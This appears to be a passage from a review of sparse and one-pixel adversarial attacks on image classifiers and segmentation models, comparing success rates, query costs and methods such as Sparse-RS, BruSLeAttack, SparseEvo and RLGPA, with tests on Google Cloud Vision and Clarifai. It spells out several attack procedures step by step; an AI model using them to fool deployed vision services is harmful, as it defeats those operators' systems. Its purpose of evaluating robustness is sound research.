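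A full run takes about 40,000 queries, 400 for each of 100 generations. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn and counted an untargeted success if any of these attacks worked, so a single image could require up to about 360,000 queries. Successful runs were shorter, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on ImageNet.

### Success rates and their conditions

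In the paper's best-known result, changing one pixel fooled a network on about 68% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Those pictures came from a version of the test set, hosted on the competition site Kaggle, that contains noise and other alterations. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the rates for the three networks as 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53%, which average 67.97%. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, the rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. These lower figures are the better estimate for clean photographs, since an altered picture may already be close to a wrong label.

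The attack fooled AlexNet, a 2012 network, on 16.04% of the ImageNet pictures. Each picture measured 227 by 227 pixels, so one pixel was about 0.002% of it. Su and colleagues used the same number of candidates and generations as for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, so a more thorough search might have found more critical pixels.

Other figures still circulate because the paper went through several versions. The blogger dnl0x00 reported a success rate of 74% for a single network in a 2017 summary. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, quotes 70.97% for three networks. The rates in a later version of the paper average 68.36%, and the last version gives 67.97%. These changes to the CIFAR-10 figure are small and partly reflect the move from one network to three. Adding results on the original pictures mattered more because it cut the rate by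 more than half.

The ImageNet success rate changed much more, from 41.23% in an intermediate version to 16.04% in the last. In the intermediate version, the winning wrong label had an average confidence of only 5.53%. The search had lowered the network's confidence in the true class without raising it for any particular other class, so the network barely favoured any of its 1,000 classes. The early rate may also have been inflated by counting pictures that the network had mislabelled before they were altered. AlexNet mislabelled 43% of the unaltered ImageNet pictures in the intermediate version. When Vargas and Su (2019) reused the attack in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, they said they would count only pictures that the network had first labelled correctly, which suggests that the original experiments had not always done so.

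More pixels helped considerably. These are the results on the Kaggle pictures from that version:

| Network | Pixels changed | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 1 | 68.71% | 19.82% |
| All Convolutional Network | 3 | 86.53% | 40.57% |
| Network-in-Network | 1 | 72.85% | 23.15% |
| Network-in-Network | 5 | 86.34% | 44.00% |

The table does not show whether changing five pixels works better than changing three, because Su and colleagues tested them on different networks. The targeted success rates depend heavily on the pair of classes. The attack often made a network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as an automobile. For one picture of a dog, changing a single pixel could produce any of the nine other labels, with a different change for each.

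Differential evolution also beat the random single-pixel changes described in the previous section, by 19 percentage points on the All Convolutional Network, 31 on Network-in-Network and 48 on VGG16. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from a better method, because Su and colleagues write that random search made 100 attempts per picture, but also that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. If 100 is correct, random search used a tiny fraction of the queries, and an attacker who pays per query might prefer it.

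### Moving the pixel

Vargas and Su's follow-up examined why changing a single pixel can fool a classifier. They ran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures against LeNet, a small early network, and ResNet, a much deeper one. It fooled LeNet on 59% of the pictures and ResNet on 33%. For each success, they then gave the same colour to a different pixel of the original picture, without searching again.

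| Position of the changed pixel | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random position | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight adjacent positions | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The rates are shares of the attacks that had worked at the original position. A neighbouring pixel was seven to ten times as likely to work as a random one. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the patches of the picture that single units in the network respond to, rather than in individual pixels. In a layer whose units each cover 3 by 3 pixels, a pixel in the middle of the picture belongs to nine patches. It shares six of them with the pixel beside it and four with a diagonal neighbour, so changing a neighbour instead disturbs many of the same units.

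This explanation is plausible and fits the clusters of vulnerable pixels in the exhaustive MNIST test, but it cannot be complete, because about two thirds of the attacks failed when the altered pixel was moved by one position. Each unit gives different weights to the pixels in its patch, so neighbours that share a patch can still have different effects. Both networks were also convolutional, meaning that they scan the picture in small patches. A comparison with a non-convolutional network would have been a stronger test.

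Vargas and Su also traced how the change travels through ResNet by comparing the signals in each layer with and without the altered pixel. They found that a small local difference could spread across most of a deep layer, but the differences from failed attacks often spread just as far. In one case the disturbance was strong in the last layer, yet the network's confidence in the correct label fell only from 100% to 99%. The spread shows how one pixel can affect the final decision, but its extent is not a reliable sign that the decision will change.

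### Objections

Hackaday's *one pixel attack fools neural networks* (2018) advised readers excited by the headlines to check the details. One important detail is the size of the pictures. In 2017, dnl0x00 doubted that the attack would scale to large pictures, and the later ImageNet result partly supports this doubt. The attack worked on ImageNet, but far less often than on smaller pictures, and the network it targeted classified only 57% of unaltered pictures correctly.

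People can often see the altered pixel because its colour usually differs sharply from its surroundings, an objection dnl0x00 also raised. In measurements, successful attacks changed each colour channel by 100 to 115 on average, out of a possible 255. The fitness score does not penalise such large changes. A visible change matters little if only software handles the picture, but a person checking uploads might notice a bright speck on a plain background.

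dnl0x00 also suspected that scaling or rotating the picture would defeat the attack. The experiment with neighbouring pixels gives this some support, because most attacks failed when the pixel moved by one position. It is only indirect evidence, since scaling and rotation change the rest of the picture as well.

The networks are old, and their results may not carry over to newer designs. Vision transformers, for example, cut a picture into square patches and compare them, so the argument about overlapping receptive fields does not apply to them directly. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies and found none that had measured whether this design protects against one-pixel changes. The studies reported their results too differently for the review to make statistically valid comparisons between them.

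The number of queries is probably the biggest obstacle to attacking a proprietary service. Even the successful runs averaged more than 12,000 queries, at least twelve times the number that Vassilev and colleagues consider typical of recent black-box attacks. The attacker must also see the model's confidence scores. On CIFAR-10, the search used the confidence in a chosen wrong class, which is close to zero at the start, so it would have no scores to guide it if the service left low-confidence labels out of its replies.

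## Later experiments: fewer queries, larger images and label-only access

The one-pixel attack worked best on 32-by-32-pixel images and needed thousands of queries for each. Later researchers changed more pixels, which let them develop attacks that work on nearly every ImageNet image, often within a few hundred queries, and eventually attacks that need no confidence scores.

In *Pixle*, Pomponi, Scardapane and Uncini (2022) tested the older one-pixel attack, letting it change five pixels and make about 5,100 queries per picture. It fooled two CIFAR-10 networks on 64.7% and 84.5% of the pictures, but two TinyImageNet networks, whose pictures measure 64 by 64 pixels, on only 21.0% and 31.9%. Picture size does not fully explain the difference, because the attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 47.7% of full-size ImageNet pictures.

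Their own attack, Pixle, succeeds without adding new colours to a picture, so extreme colours are convenient for an attacker but not necessary. It copies a few adjacent pixels to random places in the same picture and keeps the copy that most reduces the network's confidence in the true class. On the same four CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks, it succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of the pictures, using an average of 80 to 310 queries and changing an average of 20 to 59 pixels. In one ImageNet photograph of an indigo bunting, copying a single pixel made the network label the picture "vase".

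### Sparse-RS on full-size pictures

Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS, the random search described in the theory section, on 500 ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. At each step, the attack swaps a share of the changed pixels for others, and this share falls on a fixed schedule. With a budget of 50 pixels, the attack swaps ten pixels when the share is 0.2 and only one when it has dropped to 0.02.

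CornerSearch, an earlier attack from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, shows why scaling up to larger images was hard. It tries changing each pixel to each of the eight extreme colours, ranks these changes, and then tests random combinations that favour the best ones. For an ImageNet picture of 50,176 pixels, the ranking alone takes 401,408 queries, about 40 times the total that Croce and colleagues allowed Sparse-RS.

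The table gives the robust error, another name for the total error under attack, with a budget of 50 pixels.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Query budget | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | Scores | 10,000 | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 pictures) | Scores | 600,000 | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD₀ with estimated gradients | Scores | 10,000 | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| ADMM | Scores | 10,000 | 30.3% | 29.0% |
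| PGD₀ | Full access | Not applicable | 87.0% | 81.2% |

PGD₀ follows the gradient and, after each step, cuts the change back to the permitted number of pixels. ADMM first searches for any successful change and then tries to make it sparser. The low figures in the table overstate the success of the weaker attacks because they include pictures that the network mislabels without any attack. If the network mislabels a quarter of the pictures on its own, a robust error of 30.3% means that the attack succeeded on only about 7% of the rest, while 95.8% means that it succeeded on about 94%.

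By changing 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every picture the network had originally classified correctly. It needed 171 queries on average, but the median was 25, few enough for a patient person to send by hand. Since half of the pictures were misclassified so early in the search, 150 extreme-coloured pixels in nearly random places must often be enough. The one-pixel attack on ImageNet averaged 25,600 queries in its successful runs, about 150 times as many as Sparse-RS, though it changed only one pixel and was tested on a different network.

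Croce and colleagues also ran a stricter version that limits the number of individual colour values changed, so changing a pixel's red, green and blue values counts as three changes. With a limit of 50 values instead of 50 pixels, the robust error was still 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet-50.

### Learning which pixels to keep

Sparse-RS has no memory. If it removes a pixel that was doing much of the work, the margin rises and it undoes the swap, but it may waste another query on the same removal later. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, added a record of past swaps. Their attack runs as follows:

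1. Make a synthetic picture of the same size, with a random extreme colour at each pixel.
2. Try several random sets of k pixels, copying their colours from the synthetic picture into the original, and keep the best set.
3. Keep most of the current set, favouring pixels with a high weight, and fill the remaining places with new pixels. Favour new pixels whose synthetic colour differs strongly from the original one.
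4. Query the model, keep the new set if it brings the attacker closer to the goal, and update the weights.
5. Repeat from step 3, replacing fewer pixels as the search goes on.

The weight of a pixel depends on two counts. Let n be the number of rounds in which the pixel was part of the test, and a the number of times that removing it made matters worse for the attacker. The weight is then

starting weight + (a + 0.01)/(n + 0.01) − 1.

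Suppose the starting weight is 1. A pixel with n = 10 whose removal hurt the attack four times has a weight of 4.01/10.01 ≈ 0.40, and one whose removal never hurt has a weight of 0.01/10.01 ≈ 0.001. The first is about 400 times as likely to be picked when the attack chooses which pixels to keep. One printed formula counts additions instead of removals, but removals fit the surrounding text and the method's logic. The method is Bayesian in that it starts with a prior belief about every pixel and revises it after each reply.

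The synthetic picture cuts the choice at each pixel from eight colours to one, but a pixel that happens to get a useless colour stays useless for the whole attack. Vo and colleagues were surprised at how well this worked, particularly on ImageNet. The additive model in the theory section may explain this. When a large picture has many helpful pixels, the attack can succeed without most of them, and the attacker only has to find enough of those that got the right colour.

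On ImageNet, BruSLeAttack succeeded more often than Sparse-RS when both changed the same number of pixels, with budgets of up to 10,000 queries. Vo and colleagues had focused mainly on targeted attacks, for which Sparse-RS still needed many queries. In one of their examples, changing 80 pixels made a ResNet-50 classify a minibus as a warplane. In 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still listed BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

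*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) ranks all pixels before the first query, using the gradient of a surrogate model, and then works down the list. At each pixel it tries all 2³ = 8 combinations of raising or lowering red, green and blue by a fixed amount, with one query for each, and keeps the best result if it lowers the margin. The attack stops when the model gives a wrong label, and starts again from the top if it reaches the end of the list.

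One pass of GreedyPixel takes as many queries as CornerSearch needs for its ranking, but GreedyPixel keeps each improvement as it finds it and usually doesn't need to finish the pass. On an ImageNet picture, a budget of 10,000 queries covers only the first 1,250 pixels on the list, or 2.5% of the picture, so a good ranking matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues found that surrogates trained to resist attacks gave better rankings than ordinary ones, and that changing pixels in random order took more queries and made the finished picture look worse.

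GreedyPixel reports success rates close to those of attackers with full access, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These rates are not comparable with the 50-pixel results above, because GreedyPixel has no fixed pixel budget and its main form lets each colour value change only by a small ε, as in a dense attack. A second form removes the ε limit.

### Attacks that see only the label

Label-only attacks usually start from a picture that the model already labels wrongly. The attacker restores some of its pixels to the colours of the original photograph and keeps the change only if the label is still wrong.

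Suppose the original is a ten-pixel image of a dog, and the attacker starts from a picture of a cat that differs from it at every pixel. The attacker does not know that "dog" leads "cat" by 9 points on the original, or that the ten cat pixels add 1, 0, 6, 2, 0, 1, 5, 0, 3 and 2 points to "cat", for a total of 20.

```
query  restore       cat pixels left   cat's lead  label  result
1      nothing       all ten           20 − 9 = 11  cat    start
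2      1,2,3,4,5     6,7,8,9,10        11 − 9 = 2   cat    keep
3      6,7,8         9,10               5 − 9 = −4  dog    undo
4      9,10          6,7,8              6 − 9 = −3  dog    undo
5      6             7,8,9,10          10 − 9 = 1   cat    keep
6      7             8,9,10             5 − 9 = −4  dog    undo
7      8             7,9,10            10 − 9 = 1   cat    keep
8      9             7,10               7 − 9 = −2  dog    undo
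9      10            7,9                8 − 9 = −1  dog    undo
```

The attacker sees only the column of labels. After nine queries, three cat pixels are left, and restoring any one of them changes the label back to "dog". Pixels 3 and 7 would have been enough, since together they are worth 11 points, but the attacker discarded pixel 3 in the second query, when its value could not be told from the label.

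Restoring large groups of pixels to their original values saves queries at the start, when most of the changes are unnecessary, but fails more and more often later. Pointwise, the first attack of this kind, restores pixels greedily. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) introduced SparseEvo, which uses an evolutionary algorithm instead, in *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*. SparseEvo represents each candidate picture as a list with a one for each pixel taken from the starting picture and a zero for each pixel taken from the original. In every round, it combines the best list with two others and changes a few randomly chosen ones to zeros. It then queries the model with the resulting picture and replaces the worst list if the new list is better. In a published example, changing 78 of 50,176 pixels made the model classify a traffic light as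 a "street sign".

The attack in *RLGPA*, from November 2026, plans the size of each group. It splits the values that still differ from the original into groups, tests up to 32 groups with one query each, and then makes new groups from what remains. A standard group holds 0.2% of the remaining values, which is about 300 values at the start of an attack on an ImageNet picture and one value once 500 are left. Before each batch, a small neural network chooses among seven options. Each option combines a group size (half, normal or double) with a rule for which values to test first: the smallest changes, the largest changes, or those that earlier tests suggest are safe to restore. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends mostly on how much each batch restores, and it keeps what it has learned from one picture to the next.

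The researchers compared it with SparseEvo on 200 ImageNet images. The limits below are percentages of the 150,528 colour values in each image. If all three colour values change in each altered pixel, 0.1% is about 50 pixels and 0.5% is about 250. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Goal | Queries | Limit | SparseEvo, ResNet-50 | RLGPA, ResNet-50 | SparseEvo, ViT | RLGPA, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
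| Any wrong label | 2,000 | 0.1% | 21.0% | 76.5% | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Any wrong label | 2,000 | 0.5% | 68.5% | 92.0% | 74.0% | 51.5% |
| Any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.1% | 21.5% | 89.0% | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| Any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.5% | 72.0% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Chosen label | 10,000 | 0.5% | 11.5% | 27.0% | 14.0% | 49.0% |
| Chosen label | 20,000 | 0.5% | 29.0% | 75.5% | 15.5% | 73.0% |
| Chosen label | 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

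With 200 pictures, differences of a few percentage points mean little, but most of the differences here are far larger. In the last row, changing a handful of pixels rarely produced the label the attacker chose, even with 20,000 queries.

RLGPA also starts slowly. On CIFAR-10, with a chosen label and a limit of 5%, it succeeded on 24% of the pictures after 1,000 queries, against 90% for SparseEvo. After 2,000 queries it led by 99% to 95%. The researchers link the slow start to the planner's learning. The small groups probably contribute too, because even if every restoration succeeded, getting from a completely different picture down to 5% would take about 600 queries at the coarsest setting.

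The reinforcement learning may contribute little. Training clearly helped the planner, with the median number of changed values on 20 held-out images falling from 165 before training to 23 after training on 40 others. But a fixed rule that always used normal-sized groups and the record of earlier tests did about as well as the trained planner (a median of 25.5 against 24.5 on another 100 images), so an attacker could get most of the benefit with a few lines of ordinary code. Learning to choose group sizes brought no significant gain over a fixed size. Making new groups after each batch was much more important, and without it the median rose to 128.

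### The cost of losing the scores

No matched experiment measures how many extra queries an attacker needs when a service hides its scores. *RLGPA* declines to make the comparison because a reply with scores contains far more information than a label, so the two should not count as equal units. That is a fair reason not to rank methods this way, but a company deciding whether to publish scores still wants the number.

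For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a reasonable but rough guess from the results above is that a label-only attacker needs around ten times as many queries as one who sees the scores. Sparse-RS, which uses scores, averaged 171 queries on VGG with 150 pixels. The label-only RLGPA brought 92% of the ResNet-50 pictures within a limit of about 250 pixels in 2,000 queries, or about twelve times as many. The true factor could be lower, since many pictures may have met the limit well before the 2,000th query and VGG is the easier of the two networks for Sparse-RS. It could also be higher, because RLGPA had a looser pixel limit and still failed on 8% of the pictures.

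Much of the apparent disadvantage of label-only access came from the weakness of early methods. With 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.1% of the pixels, SparseEvo succeeded on 21.5% of the ResNet-50 images and RLGPA on 89.0%, though both received only labels from the same network. Sparse-RS, which used scores, had reached a robust error of 95.8% on a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries and 50 pixels. Hiding scores is now a modest obstacle to an attacker who can make a few thousand queries and will accept any wrong label.

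The query count also leaves out the quality of the final picture and the work of finding a starting one. In the ten-pixel example, an attacker with scores could change each pixel of the dog picture separately, see from the ten replies that pixels 3 and 7 matter most, and confirm the pair with an eleventh query. The label-only attacker used nine queries but ended up with a worse picture. RLGPA's count includes one query to check the starting picture and none for finding it.

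### A label for every pixel

Semantic segmentation models label each pixel of an image, for example as "road" or "person". A label-only attack on such a model is in one way easier than an attack on a classifier, because each query returns a label for every pixel and the attacker can use the number of changed labels much like a score.

In August 2026, Song, Go and colleagues published *SegPAR*, the first systematic study of sparse label-only attacks on segmentation. They adapted existing attacks and found that a method based on reinforcement learning spent most of its queries on a few regions where the predictions were easy to change. Their own version looks for weak pixels in one class at a time, such as road, cars or people.

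They also changed the reward. The old reward counted every pixel whose label had changed since the previous step, so the attack was rewarded even when a wrong label changed back to the right one. The new reward gives +1 for a pixel whose label changes from the model's original prediction, −1 for a pixel that returns to it, and 0 for a pixel that changes from one wrong label to another.

The usual measure of quality here is the mean intersection over union. If a model marks 80 pixels as road, 100 are really road and 60 are in both groups, the value for "road" is 60/(80 + 100 − 60) = 0.5. The average over all classes is 1 for a perfect model. These are the results on 100 pictures from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with at most 1,000 queries per picture:

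| Model | Type | Before attack | Under SparseEvo | Under SegPAR | Pixels changed by SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | Convolutional | 0.798 | 0.228 | 0.101 | 3.33% |
| PSPNet | Convolutional | 0.793 | 0.246 | 0.057 | 3.53% |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 0.802 | 0.602 | 0.341 | 3.96% |
| SETR | Transformer | 0.780 | 0.602 | 0.481 | 3.89% |

SparseEvo changed more of the picture than SegPAR in every case, between 4.5% and 5.7%. Both convolutional models became almost useless. A full Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, and 3.5% of that would be about 70,000, so the attack is sparse by definition but changes far more than a few pixels. Song and colleagues note that traffic signs, traffic lights and people were among the classes that suffered early, within about 200 queries.

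### Strokes, and attacks without queries

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, autumn 2026) relaxes the sparse attack by covering about 1% or 2% of a picture with short coloured lines. In the untargeted tests, each line is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack uses the classifier's scores. It tries 25 random lines, keeps the best, and repeats this until the lines cover the planned area. It then removes one line at a time and looks for a better replacement.

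On a ResNet-50 with 2% coverage and up to 10,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of the pictures with an average of 796 queries. Under the same conditions, a version of Sparse-RS that places one solid patch succeeded on 92.4% with an average of 1,557. The 2% limit applies to the average over a batch, so some pictures may exceed it. Two per cent of an ImageNet picture is about 1,000 pixels, and Sparse-RS did nearly as well with a twentieth of that budget. The advantage for the attacker is that a person may mistake the lines for scratches or marks. In designing the attack, Gupta and colleagues do not assume that anyone could reproduce the lines on a real object.

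The other line of work uses no queries. In a sparse transfer attack, a generator network learns from a surrogate model to produce changes that should also fool other models. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, found that earlier generators became much less effective when training pushed them to change fewer pixels. Their method adjusts that pressure after each pass through the training data, raising it when the generator changes too many pixels and lowering it when it changes too few.

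Their changes cover about 10% of the pixels and move each colour value by at most 10 out of 255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the better of two improved generators fooled five other convolutional networks on an average of 42.1% of the pictures, up from 33.0% without the adjustment. The average rose from 9.1% to 13.5% on five transformers. Rates varied widely between individual networks, with 73.8% on Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate, and 13.5% on Inception-v3.

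These rates also depend on how one counts pixels. The 10% is an average, and a generator may exceed it on difficult pictures. When Song and Jung counted every picture above 10% as a failure, the success rates of the two unadjusted generators fell to 8.0% and 6.4%, averaged over all ten targets. Conventional attacks that follow the surrogate's gradient, which had looked weaker than these generators, now did better, at 12.8% and 13.6%. The adjusted generators did better still. Even so, an attacker who can send a few hundred queries is much more likely to succeed than one who can send none.

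### Convolutional networks and transformers

Vision transformers seem to withstand sparse attacks somewhat better, but the advantage is small when attackers can change enough pixels and make enough queries. In the minibus example, which is a single picture, Vo and colleagues had to change 220 pixels to fool a transformer and 80 to fool the ResNet-50. In the larger label-only test, RLGPA with 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.1% succeeded on 89.0% of the pictures with the ResNet-50 and 63.0% with the transformer. At a limit of 0.5%, the rates were 99.5% and 98.0%.

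Other results make it hard to find a general gap between transformers and convolutional networks. SparseEvo did better against the transformer than against the ResNet-50 in all four untargeted comparisons in the table. Strokes covering 2% of the image fooled three transformers on 95.2% to 99.8% of images, and four convolutional networks on 98.4% to 100%.

The clearest advantage for transformers is in segmentation, where SETR kept a score of 0.481 and PSPNet only 0.057. Song and colleagues attribute this to transformers' use of context from the whole image, which reduces the effect of a local disturbance. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the models differ in other ways. The low transfer rates to transformers are even weaker evidence, because the surrogate was a convolutional network and a transformer may have been too unlike it. A fair test would repeat the experiment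 with a transformer as the surrogate.

### The laboratory as a target

In all of the experiments above, the researchers ran the target model themselves. Most used public weights, and they knew exactly how the software prepared each image. They therefore avoided several difficulties that an outsider would face.

Image size is one obstacle to using these attacks on a deployed service. Croce and colleagues resized their photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack, so each pixel they changed reached the network as they had set it. A service accepts larger uploads and shrinks them itself. If it reduces a photograph of 2,240 by 2,240 pixels by averaging blocks of 10 by 10, the attacker has to change all 100 pixels in a block to control one pixel of the network's input. A 50-pixel attack then has to change 5,000 pixels in the upload, and the blocks must line up with the service's grid. An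 attacker who doesn't know whether the service crops the picture first, or how it shrinks it, has to find out with further queries or search on the full-size upload.

Gupta and colleagues attacked many images at once on a single graphics processor and needed 0.22 seconds per image, with an average of about 800 queries each. At one query per second, the same attack would take 13 minutes per image, and a targeted label-only attack using 20,000 queries would take five and a half hours. The researchers also faced no fees or daily query limits.

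Nobody was watching for attacks in these experiments, though the attacks would be easy to detect because, apart from jumps at the start, each query is nearly the same image as the one before. In the SparseEvo paper, Vo and colleagues noted that a system could recognise a long series of similar inputs as fraud, and gave this as one reason to keep the number of queries low. The success rates in this section don't include any attacker whose account was closed partway through.

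The score-based attacks also had complete and exact scores for every class. If a service rounds its confidences, a small improvement in the margin may not show up in the reply. Vo and colleagues also tried BruSLeAttack on Google Cloud Vision, which makes it the only one of these attacks tested on a model outside the laboratory.

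## Tests on commercial image-recognition services

Researchers have attacked commercial image services since 2016, almost always with dense attacks. The test closest to the sparse attacks in the previous sections covered only ten pictures. The dense tests are still relevant because they show what an outsider can achieve with the replies a commercial service actually returns.

### Training a surrogate on the target's replies

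Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers on the servers of three companies: MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They used only the labels and threw away the confidences that Amazon returned. Their method, substitute training, builds a surrogate from the target's own replies:

1. Collect a small set of suitable pictures, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
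2. Send them to the target and note its labels.
3. Train a surrogate on these pictures and labels.
4. Make a new picture from each old one by moving every pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for the target's label.
5. Send the new pictures to the target, add them and their labels to the collection, and train the surrogate again.

Each round of steps 4 and 5 doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 pictures into 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400. The attacker then applies the one-step gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues to the surrogate and sends the resulting pictures to the target. Step 4 is essential, because surrogates failed to learn from the target's labels when the researchers used random noise as the extra training pictures.

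MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits when the surrogate's training began with 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it began with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The two surrogates labelled only 81.2% and 67.0% of unaltered digits correctly, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the target. With simpler surrogates and 800 queries, the error rates were 96.19% on Amazon's classifier and 88.94% on Google's. All these figures include the 5% to 8% of digits that the classifiers got wrong without any attack, so the success rates on digits they normally got right are at most about one point lower.

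However, these were easy targets. Papernot and colleagues had created all three classifiers on their own accounts by uploading MNIST, so they knew the classes and the training data, though not the algorithm. According to Amazon's documentation, its classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model like the four-pixel example in the first section.

The changes were also large and spread across many pixels. An ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets each pixel value change by up to 76 out of 255, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8. A digit stays readable after that, but most photographs would look damaged.

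The researchers also tried a sparse method, but only on their own digit classifier. Changing 56 of the 784 pixels fooled it on an average of 14.7% of the pictures, and changing 224 fooled it on 55.5%.

### Clarifai

A model trained on a company's own data is a harder target because the attacker does not even know the list of classes. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried a dense transfer attack on Clarifai, which sells image labelling. They used several ImageNet networks at once to turn 100 photographs into targeted adversarial examples, then sent Clarifai only the finished images. Clarifai mislabelled many of them, but gave only 18% a label close to the target label. The researchers could not require an exact match because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's.

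In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) attacked two more specialised Clarifai models without a surrogate. One recognises over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidences, but the attack used only the top name. Like the sparse label-only attacks, this Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong. It then repeatedly takes a small random step sideways and a small step towards the original photograph. The attack counted as a success if the model named a different brand or celebrity, or gave no answer.

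Brendel and colleagues show five successful attacks on each Clarifai model but give no success rate. They found these models harder to fool than ImageNet networks. For a few logos, such as Shell's, the change was as small as in the laboratory. For most pictures, the mean squared change was between 0.001 and 0.01 with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, so a typical value moved by 8 to 25 steps out of 255. Some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise. The attack is dense, meaning that it changes pixels throughout the picture, and it can be slow. On a ResNet-50 in the laboratory, it took about 1.2 million queries per picture to shrink the change as far as possible, although far fewer were enough to make the change hard to see.

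### The partial-information attack on Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision returns scores for a handful of labels. An attacker who wants it to call a photograph of skiers "dog" has nothing to work with at first, because "dog" is not in the reply and so has no score to raise. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, solved this by starting from the other end:

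1. Take a photograph of a dog that the service labels "dog".
2. Choose a wide limit ε and move every colour value of the dog picture to within ε of the matching value in the skiing picture.
3. Estimate how to raise the score for "dog". Add a pattern of faint random noise and query, then subtract the same pattern and query again. If adding it gives the higher score, the pattern points the right way. Average over many patterns.
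4. Move the picture a little in the estimated direction, tighten ε slightly and repeat the adjustment of step 2.
5. Check that "dog" is still in the reply. If it has dropped out, try a smaller move. If that fails as well, loosen ε again and tighten it more slowly from then on.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until ε is as small as planned and "dog" is the top label.

Suppose one colour value is 60 in the dog picture and 200 in the skiing picture. In the laboratory, ε started at 0.5, or 127.5 steps out of 255, so the value had to be at least 73 and the attacker would raise it from 60 to 73. Once ε has shrunk to 0.1, the value must lie between 175 and 225. By then every part of the picture is close to the skiing picture, but the classifier still labels it a dog.

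On Google Cloud Vision, the attack stopped at ε = 0.1. The final picture shows skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog-like mammal" and then, correctly, "snow". This dense attack was the first targeted attack on the service, and it was shown on a single picture. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, also reports an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. The researchers lowered the scores of all gun-related labels together because they did not want to count a switch between similar labels, such as "tabby cat" to "Persian cat", as an error.

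Their laboratory tests, on an ImageNet network with ε = 0.05 and randomly chosen target classes, are much larger:

| What the attacker sees | Pictures | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidences for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its confidence | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

Dense targeted attacks needed about four times as many queries when the attacker could see only the highest confidence as when all confidences were visible, and over 200 times as many when the attacker could see only the label. Label-only methods have improved a great deal since, so the 200-fold increase is probably much smaller today. The same comparison is missing for sparse attacks.

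### Later tests, and what they counted as success

Three later papers reported success rates on Google Cloud Vision rather than results for single pictures. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a score-based attack that picks a colour value at random, raises or lowers it by a fixed amount and keeps the change if the score falls. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) described an attack that prepares a picture on 20 surrogate models at once and uses the target's responses to adjust each surrogate's weight. *StyLess* (2023) described a pure transfer attack from one ResNet-50, designed to rely less on style features that other networks may not share. The table lists their results alongside those from Vo and colleagues' test of BruSLeAttack.

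| Attack | Pictures | Queries per picture | What counted as success | Result | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 50 | Up to 5,000 | The three original top labels are gone | 70% | Scattered colour values, no pixel budget |
| Surrogate ensemble search | 100 | 2.9 on average | The top label is different | 91% | Dense, ε = 12 |
| StyLess | 1,000 | None before the final picture | The top label is different | 85.2% | Dense |
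| BruSLeAttack | 10 | Up to 5,000 | A chosen label is on top | 10 of 10 | Sparse, about 250 pixels |

The 91% and 70% success rates are not directly comparable because the tests defined success differently. StyLess and the surrogate search only had to change the top label, while SimBA had to remove three labels from the reply. Google's labels overlap, and several can be true of the same picture, so a new top label is not always an error. In an example from Guo and colleagues, SimBA altered a picture of camera equipment so that the service returned "gun", "weapon" and "firearm", with "gun" and "weapon" at 94% each. If a picture with those scores really showed a gun, a tiny change that put "gun" ahead of "weapon" would count as a success for StyLess or the surrogate search, even though the service had made no mistake.

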